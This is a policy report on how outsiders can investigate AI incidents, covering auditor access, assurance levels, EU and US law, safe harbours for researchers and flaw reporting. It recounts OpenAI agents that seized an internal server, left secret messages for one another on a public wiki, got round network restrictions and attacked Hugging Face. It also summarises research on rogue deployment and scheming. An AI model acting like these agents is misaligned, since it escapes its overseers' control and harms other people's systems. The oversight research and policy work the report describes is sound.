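Auditors need different access for different failures. The table shows what each kind can reveal and what it leaves open.

| Access | Failures it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces, such as wiki edits | Damage to other people's systems, including failures the developer has not seen or has withheld | Who ran the agents, and why they acted |
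| An ordinary account or API | Failures that anyone can reproduce, such as wrong voting information or safeguards that are weak in some languages | How often real users meet the failure, and what unreleased models do |
| Logs and transcripts | Break-ins and other actions that left no public trace | Why the system acted, and whether records are missing |
| Model reasoning | Deliberate rule-breaking, and attempts to deceive | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
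| Unreleased models, and versions without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, and misbehaviour that recurs under controlled conditions | What happened in a particular past incident |
| Training data and records | Illegal material, and training that may have encouraged bad behaviour | Whether the behaviour appears in use |
| Internal documents and staff | Warnings that the company misread, and failures it withheld | Problems that nobody at the company noticed |

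An auditor with one of the deeper kinds of access in the table can still miss what someone else finds using only public traces. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol for which OpenAI had provided the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. On the same day, according to OpenAI, an agent first took administrator control of the company's internal package server. METR was testing the model through an API and could not see that server. The German wiki, by contrast, was open to anyone who thought to look there.

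Access to documents and staff is particularly important for telling whether a developer misread a failure or withheld it. Transcripts can show that an alarm went off, but only emails, meeting notes or interviews can show who heard about it and what they decided. This is why outsiders still don't know when OpenAI's executives learned of the wiki.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much checking supports its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. More than 40 people co-wrote the paper, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that could gain work if companies adopted the scheme.

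| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an API, with their reasoning, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between written policy and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to models' inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews across several departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
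| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, relevant internal communications and all relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

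Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They considered level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with substantial investment. Their very rough cost estimates range from $300,000 for a short level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

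The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At level 2, the auditor still assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that nobody is hiding anything. The first Hugging Face transcripts show how easily a sample can be unrepresentative. Nobody had accused OpenAI of deception, but the transcripts covered less than a third of the relevant activity, so an auditor who treated them as a fair sample would have been wrong.

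The Hugging Face inquiry only partly fits the scheme. It used raw transcripts and staff interviews, as a level 2 audit would, but took days instead of months and covered one incident. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was broader. METR worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether their newest models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would operate inside the company without its knowledge or permission. According to a summary by the podcast host Wiblin, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment.

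That warning was timely, since agents at OpenAI set up their first secret message board the same month. But the study drew partly on a questionnaire that the companies answered, and a company can't report an incident that its staff haven't noticed. An assessment like this can identify a weakness common to several developers, which no single company could do, but it is less suited to discovering that one of them already has a problem.

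### Assessors on the inside

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against the people overseeing them, is sending six people for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it.

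The auditors have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

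A rule that involves management in the conversation is likely to deter the employees with the most awkward things to say. It also makes misread failures harder to find, since the person who knows about an ignored warning may not be on the approved list. Brundage and colleagues' scheme places interviews with all relevant staff and access to safety-related internal messages at level 3. Altman's promise suggested access close to that level, but the pilot looks more like level 2.

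Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one term worth copying, which allows Apollo to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. If the pilot ends without finding a problem, readers will know not to take that as proof that none exists.

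### What the law requires now

European law gives outsiders some rights of access, but none that would have let them investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers attached to a research organisation can apply through a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they need it to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A platform can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then suggest another way to provide what the researchers need. Qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, are also entitled to the platform's public data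 and don't have to go through a regulator for it.

Article 40 is useful for investigating failures that spread on a large platform, such as the sexualised images that Grok posted on X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 does not cover an AI developer's training runs or internal tests. Volunteers without an institution would also struggle to qualify, because applicants must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

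The EU's AI Act applies more directly. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access required for the evaluation.

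A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories commit to testing their riskiest models internally and having qualified outside evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. After release, they should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards, though the developer still chooses the evaluators.

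These rules do more to get models tested than to get incidents investigated. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a research model that a company never intends to sell, since the Act's duties apply to models on the European market.

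American rules are weaker. California officials said that the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI safety law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger duties to share information. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the federal government. Federal agencies published guidance the same month, but it is voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

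The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would go further by requiring outside safety reviews of advanced models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan. A developer's support makes the bill more likely to pass, but who selects the reviewers and what they can see will matter more than the general principle.

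### What investigators on the open web need

Volunteers and small nonprofits will rarely get internal access at a developer, and many don't want to depend on one. They could do much more if they had three things that don't require a developer's invitation.

Independent auditors need a reliable way to tell whose agent they have found. GovAI recommends that governments require better attribution. A developer could publish the internet addresses that its agents use, or have each agent sign its requests digitally. Unlike an account name, a signature is hard to fake, because a prankster would need the company's secret key. In the German case, investigators spent weeks inferring the agent's origin from visitor logs, when checking a signature could have taken seconds.

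Identifiers have two drawbacks. A website could recognise an agent being tested and feed it false answers, which would spoil the test. An agent that has escaped through someone else's server may carry no identifier. Developers could reduce the first problem by keeping some addresses private. A site owner could then send a developer an address and a time, and the developer would say within a few days whether the visitor was its agent. The second problem has no easy solution, but most of the known agent activity on public websites did not involve such escapes.

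Investigators also need developers to keep records. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's transcripts lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the team estimated them from clues such as agents checking the clock. Most estimates were accurate to within minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. Many transcripts also had small gaps. A sensible rule would require developers to keep exact times, complete transcripts, the agents' reasoning and a working copy of the model for long enough that an outsider could still raise a question months later.

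Finally, developers should promptly notify the owners of affected websites. Owners often hold private visitor logs, which may be the only evidence that doesn't come from the developer, and they may delete these logs after a few weeks unless someone tells them not to. By early September, OpenAI had still not notified the German wiki's host. Anthropic did better after one of its models, during tests between May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government. A duty to inform federal officials would not have helped the German host, so the law would need to mention private owners as well.

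### Should governments create an accident investigator?

Four days after the wiki findings appeared, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. Its job is to find the cause of an accident and recommend how to prevent another, but it does not regulate or punish airlines. It can demand evidence, and it decides for itself what to examine and conclude.

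CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed an investigative safety board for AI. It argues that finding the root causes of significant incidents would help developers improve their systems and governments write better rules. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, but does not insist on a particular institution. Including near misses makes sense because OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

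A body with legal powers would fix the main weaknesses of the METR inquiry. It could choose its own dates and follow up a researcher's remark about earlier message boards, without worrying about being invited back. It could also compare incidents across companies, which might have revealed much sooner the contractor's mistake that affected both Anthropic and Meta.

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist giving auditors access. Transcripts and training records can reveal how a company builds its models, and competitors or foreign governments want them. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An agency that held copies from every developer would be an attractive target. Investigations of consumer chatbots would also involve people's private conversations, whereas the Hugging Face case mostly concerned transcripts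 of tests.

These concerns justify controlling where investigators work and what they publish, but not withholding the evidence from them. Financial auditors and companies considering a merger routinely handle secrets under strict conditions. AI investigators could work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, and a company could divide the most sensitive material between teams so that no one sees it all. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side protect its secrets during a test, though only on small systems. OpenAI showed METR's team unredacted transcripts and restricted what the team could publish. Under a statutory scheme, the investigator would make the final decision about redactions, subject to a quick appeal by the company.

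American air accident law offers a useful precedent. NTSB investigators listen to cockpit voice recordings. The agency does not normally release the audio, but it can publish relevant parts of the transcript. An AI investigator could similarly read agents' reasoning and publish only the relevant parts. The manufacturer's engineers can help the NTSB with technical questions, but they do not write its conclusions. An AI investigator would need the same kind of help, because few people outside a developer understand its internal systems.

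Independence from the government is harder to guarantee. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An investigator who reports to the White House might go easy on a company the president favours, or be harsh on one he dislikes. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because it might need to criticise that department. An AI board might likewise need to criticise the government if it had to examine a model that the government uses, or a test that a government institute had approved.

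A new board would also need time to recruit people with the right skills, and private auditors may adapt faster. Brundage and colleagues prefer a range of private auditors supervised by a public body, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the government's expertise. The two ideas are fairly compatible, since auditors could do routine checks while the board handled serious accidents.

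A board can't investigate an incident that nobody reports. An airline can't easily hide a crash, but OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for six weeks without the public noticing. A board that waited for developers to notify it would miss many of the failures that developers withhold and nearly all of those they don't see. It should be able to open a case on evidence from a volunteer or the owner of a small website, and to require the developer to say whether the agents involved were its own.

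## What legal risks do investigators run, and what would protect them?

Volunteers and small nonprofits cannot compel a developer to hand over evidence the way a government accident board could. If they investigate using the wrong method, they can lose an account, be sued or even break the criminal law. Reading a public wiki carries almost no legal risk, but asking a chatbot for forbidden answers usually breaches its terms of use.

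### Losing an account

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or generate harmful material. Researchers have to try to do these things to test whether the safeguards work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the account holders, so readers can't judge whether the suspensions were fair.

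The paper describes the case of one of its 23 co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had found that the image generator Midjourney produced pictures very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, and the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open another account. In its terms, Midjourney threatened to "come find" users whose knowing infringement cost it money.

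A ban hurts a researcher more than it hurts an ordinary user, because the researcher often needs the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers therefore choose milder tests, such as producing text instead of shocking images. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among themselves and their colleagues. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it may understate the problem.

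Some researchers avoid the risk by studying models they can download and run on their own computers. But few of the most widely used products are available this way, and companies can suspend a researcher's account on the others without going to court.

### Computer misuse law

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows criminal prosecutions and civil lawsuits. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access, which would have made many ordinary users criminals.

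The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court ruled that this did not violate the law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The court did not decide whether a written rule can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account therefore has a fairly good but not certain defence.

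Companies may still call such research hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's testing of OpenAI's model was hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

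This policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law, and the department could withdraw it without asking Congress. It also may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, since that may not count as security research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for research on AI safety. In 2024 the Justice Department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that works on security law.

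### Copyright law and jailbreaks

Section 1201 of America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can exempt certain uses. Security researchers already have an exemption. In 2023 a petitioner requested another for research on bias in generative AI. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote to the Office to support protecting AI research.

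The Office held three days of hearings in April 2024 on this and other proposals. That October it turned down the request, which by then concerned research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. But its reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024), were better news for researchers than the result. The Office thought an exemption unnecessary partly because Section 1201 does not apply to several common methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three:

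- using prompts that bypass a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

If a company threatens a researcher under Section 1201 for one of these, the researcher can now cite the Office's reasoning. That helps, but less than an exemption would, and only against claims under Section 1201. Someone who opens a new account after a ban may still be breaching a contract, and the company could argue that the ban withdrew any authorisation under the CFAA. Breaking encryption to study a system for bias probably still violates Section 1201, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

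The next review has already begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond, and supporters can reply until 22 March. If this round produced an exemption for AI research, it would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Until an exemption takes effect, researchers will have to rely on the reasoning from 2024.

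### Lawsuits and visa bans

A company can sue over research even when its case is weak. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. CCDH had published reports criticising how X dealt with hate speech and misinformation. X accused it of breaching a contract and violating the CFAA, partly because CCDH had used scraping (collecting web pages automatically).

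A federal judge in California dismissed X Corp's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The institute, which defends free speech, had supported CCDH in court. Its *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* argued that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism or to recover money for damage to their reputation. Gowri Nayar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the suit as an attempt to stifle criticism. X appealed, and the foundation joined other organisations in asking the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

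The ruling doesn't make all scraping legally safe. X wanted compensation for the effects of critical reports, which made the suit look like an attack on speech. A company that claimed only the cost of dealing with the scraping might have a better case.

Defending a lawsuit is also expensive, whatever the result. X sued Media Matters, an American watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing next to extremist posts, and also brought cases in Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an American appeals court lifted an order blocking the foreign cases, because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars. A much smaller bill could force a volunteer group to close. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had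 stopped studying X for fear that Musk would sue them.

The American government has also acted against researchers directly. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Imran Ahmed, who heads CCDH, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

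The government objected to these people's work on social media, not to any investigation of AI agents. But some of the same groups now examine AI products, so a European investigator with family or work in the United States has to take the risk seriously. A developer's promise not to sue would not protect the investigator from government action.

### Images that are illegal to make

In many countries it is a crime to make or possess images of child sexual abuse, even for research. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce them may commit the crime if it does. A company can't waive this liability. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own.

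David Thiel avoided holding illegal files when he examined LAION-5B by matching hashes, but researchers can't use that method to learn what a model is able to create. Collecting a chatbot's public output, as the groups that counted Grok's images did, can also leave a researcher holding illegal files.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The exception would not protect volunteers unless they worked with an authorised body. This restriction seems reasonable, because the images themselves do harm and a wider exception would be easy to abuse. But the authorised testers should include some that don't depend on developers, or outsiders will have no way to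 check a company's claim that its model is safe.

### A password on a stranger's website

Suppose a volunteer in the United States is searching for traces of AI agents and finds a stranger's website where agents have left one another messages. One message contains the username and password for a company's database. In a similar real case, Kenneth Russell DeGraff found a user's access key on a public statistics page while tracing OpenAI's agents.

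Reading the messages carries little risk. The page has no login, so the volunteer hasn't entered anything off limits. In 2022 a federal appeals court took a similar view of public web pages in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, although only at a preliminary stage. People who read public pages can still be threatened with prosecution. In 2021 a reporter in Missouri noticed that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of its public pages. The newspaper told the state and waited until the problem was fixed to publish, but the governor still called for a prosecution. The local prosecutor eventually declined to bring charges.

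Copying the messages is somewhat riskier. The site's terms may forbid automated collection, and European privacy law may apply if the messages contain personal details. The volunteer needs a record of the page but not a usable password, so it would be sensible to save the page with the password blacked out, note the address and time, and ask the site's owner to preserve the original. A public web archive, where investigators would normally send such a page, could keep displaying the password after the owner had deleted it.

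Trying the password is the step most likely to be a crime, because a password is a clear technical barrier and finding one in public doesn't give anyone permission to use it. The volunteer may want to know whether it works, since a working password makes the finding more serious. The Justice Department's policy might not help, because the volunteer could report the leak without logging in.

Other countries can be just as strict. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for looking into a company's database with a password found in plain text in the company's software. The programmer had then reported that customers' data was exposed. British computer misuse law also has no general defence for good-faith research.

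Publishing the messages is fairly safe if the volunteer removes the password and waits until its owner has changed it. Publishing a working password would help thieves and make it hard to claim good faith. The volunteer could also face a libel suit for naming the wrong company as the agents' operator, so the volunteer's report should say how strong the evidence is.

OpenAI, which developed the agents, can promise not to sue over tests of its own systems, but only the database's owner could have authorised the volunteer to log in. This limits how much any developer's safe harbour can protect investigators on the open web.

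### What a safe harbour would promise

A safe harbour is a promise or law that shields good-faith research from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. Longpre and colleagues drafted one for AI companies to adopt voluntarily. It would stop a company from suing researchers (legal protection) or locking them out (technical protection). Researchers need both, because a company that has given up the right to sue can still close their accounts.

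| Protection | The company promises to | What this would change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Make no DMCA claim over bypassing the protections on its covered services | Would protect methods that the Copyright Office's 2024 reasoning leaves out |
| Legal | Treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws | Removes the company's argument that a jailbreak is hacking |
| Legal | Waive any terms of use that forbid the research, for that purpose only | Prevents the company from suing for breach of those terms |
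| Legal | Make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else takes legal action | Could help the researcher's defence, but can't stop the other party |
| Technical | Not limit research because it goes against the company's interests | Protects embarrassing findings, though a bad motive is hard to prove |
| Technical | Offer an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review | Makes it harder to favour friendly researchers |
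| Technical | Offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account | Lets a suspended researcher challenge the decision |
| Technical | Restore accounts that it has penalised for good-faith research | Undoes a wrongful ban, after some delay |

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report vulnerabilities promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for as long as releasing them would be illegal
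- avoid invading privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for its users
- leave other people's data alone and, if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

The value of these promises depends heavily on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta's and Anthropic's policies each gave the company "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A researcher who had just embarrassed the company could hardly rely on such a promise. Under the proposal, the company could not be the only judge, and researchers could justify their conduct in court.

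A company could organise the technical protections in two ways. Trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for a project using Meta's data. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access and let researchers appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer. Advance approval takes more power away from the company, but only if the company doesn't choose all of these organisations.

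The proposal would protect researchers from civil claims by the company but not from prosecution, which only governments can rule out. It was also written for people who test a company's product, so it would help someone testing ChatGPT more than someone searching old wikis.

### Would bad actors hide behind it?

Criminals could call themselves researchers. Someone who had extracted instructions for a weapon might, for example, claim to have been testing the model's safeguards.

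Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did rather than who they claimed to be. Anyone claiming it would need to show that they had followed the rules, including the duty to report what they found. A criminal would struggle to fake compliance later, because the company would know whether it had received a report. Anyone who broke the law would face the same legal risk as before. The current rules mainly discourage honest researchers from studying flaws that malicious users are already exploiting.

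This answer is convincing for the legal protections, which matter only after the event, but less so for the technical ones. If a model gives someone dangerous biological instructions, a later finding that the person acted in bad faith can't undo the disclosure. In the most dangerous areas, companies should therefore be able to suspend an account before hearing an appeal, or require advance approval from a trusted university. They have much less reason to do either when someone is testing for bias, wrong election dates or copied pictures.

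### Who has adopted one?

OpenAI did the most in response to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found it unclear what these terms covered. Other companies' promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, offered comprehensive protection.

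HackerOne runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to find security flaws, often for a reward. In January 2026 it announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the framework builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. HackerOne's customers can adopt it alongside the company's 2022 safe harbour for ordinary software (MSSP Alert, *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*).

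A shared policy would spare researchers from interpreting a different one for every company. But HackerOne's framework protects researchers only once a customer adopts it, and neither the announcement nor the early press coverage shows that any leading AI developer has done so. Anthropic already receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, but that doesn't mean it has accepted the AI terms. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in more companies inviting outside testers.

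Legislators have done more for security researchers than for people who test AI for other failures. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt good-faith security research under strict conditions, including prompt reporting. European Union laws require software manufacturers and operators of critical infrastructure to have a process for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, but this requirement doesn't necessarily protect the people who send the reports. In the United States, researchers still depend mainly on prosecutors' policies and companies' promises for protection.

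### How should a flaw report travel?

An investigator who finds a problem in an AI system needs to report it. A flaw report is a structured notice of the problem, sent to people who can fix it or are affected by it. Software companies have handled similar reports for about three decades. The person who finds the flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Some evidence suggests that disclosure by outsiders makes software companies release repairs much sooner.

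The system for AI is far less developed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 reporting channels, run by developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, by security bodies and by public databases. They found five main faults:

- **Channels are hard to find.** Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use for a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports.
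- **The scope is confusing.** Some channels take only security vulnerabilities, some only incidents that have already happened, and others accept both. They also classify harms in different ways.
- **The forms collect different information.** The shortest has seven fields and the longest 53. Most don't record details a developer needs, such as the exact version of the model or whether the reporter used the website or an API.
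- **Recipients seldom pass reports on.** There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when a flaw probably affects several models. The researcher has to fill in a new form for each company.
- **There is little guidance on illegal images.** A researcher who attaches one as evidence may commit a crime, but only one of the 12 channels has instructions for this case.

The team's answer is an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a researcher write one report and send it to many recipients. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have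 up to 30.

The form then suggests recipients, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. The researcher chooses among them or downloads the report and sends it privately. By default the service doesn't store reports, which matters because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. The reports have a standard machine-readable format, so a recipient could add them to its own system automatically.

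Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and problems with describing uploaded files, which the team then fixed. This testing was useful, but it doesn't show that people will report more flaws or that companies will repair them faster, and the team leaves those questions to future research. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to the form. Its success will depend on whether they do and whether anyone reads the reports.

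The form suits a chatbot's flaw better than the password on the stranger's website, because it uses the AI system's name to identify the developer, and an investigator on the open web may not know that name. A small website's owner is also unlikely to be on any list of recipients. The volunteer should first warn the password's owner, so that they can change it, then the website's owner, and then the suspected developer. If nobody knows whose agents are involved, the volunteer could send the report to a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and several companies deal with a shared vulnerability. The volunteer can report to public databases once the password no longer works.

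The customary 90 days' notice would be much too long for agents that are still running, because a developer can stop a test in minutes, while repairing software can take months. A few days would usually be enough, and less if the agents are damaging other people's systems.

### Going to the press first

The researchers who found the German wiki took their findings to Reuters without giving OpenAI a copy, and OpenAI complained. Such a decision is easiest to defend when the developer probably already knows about the failure, publication won't help anyone exploit it, and the public would benefit from hearing about it soon.

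The wiki case met these conditions fairly well. OpenAI had probably known for weeks, so it might have learned nothing new from a private report, and the agents had stopped editing the wiki. The company had also just left the wiki out of its report on the Hugging Face attack. However, some posts described ways around OpenAI's network restrictions, which was a reason for caution. A short warning about those posts would have let OpenAI check that it had closed the gaps, without giving it control over the story.

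Fear that a company will delete evidence is a weaker reason to stop waiting than the company's previous silence, since investigators can save the evidence first. An investigator has little reason to keep waiting if a developer has ignored a clear report for weeks or has no working channel for reports.

Investigators should not go to the press first when a flaw is still unfixed and easy to exploit. Citizen Lab waited for Apple's repair because publishing earlier could have exposed millions of iPhone users. Investigators who find a working password should not go to the press first either, even if they distrust the developer, because publishing it would probably hurt someone other than the developer.

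Researchers who go to the press first can also lose their legal protection. Someone relying on a safe harbour with a 90-day waiting period would lose it by publishing on the first day. The wiki researchers risked less because they were reading a public website and did not need OpenAI's permission.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees who help outside investigators risk their jobs and often a lawsuit over confidentiality. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not give the same explicit protection to an employee who tells a journalist or a visiting auditor. The EU's whistleblower rules can also protect public disclosure, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Whistleblower Protection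 Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would forbid retaliation against workers who report AI dangers or violations to the government or within their company. Any such law should also cover honest conversations with auditors the company has invited, because the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI concerned that kind of contact.

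## Who can pay for independent investigation without controlling it?

Investigators need money for staff, computing and lawyers. A funder who provides a large share of that money has some influence over what the investigators examine, even without seeking it.

### What an investigation costs

METR took no fee from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits for OpenAI's models. That is roughly one METR researcher's annual salary. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of a job advertisement that METR posted in March, gives a range of $285,548 to $503,116.

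A donor could have covered the $400,000, but METR also needed unusually high limits on how quickly it could send requests, and only OpenAI could grant those.

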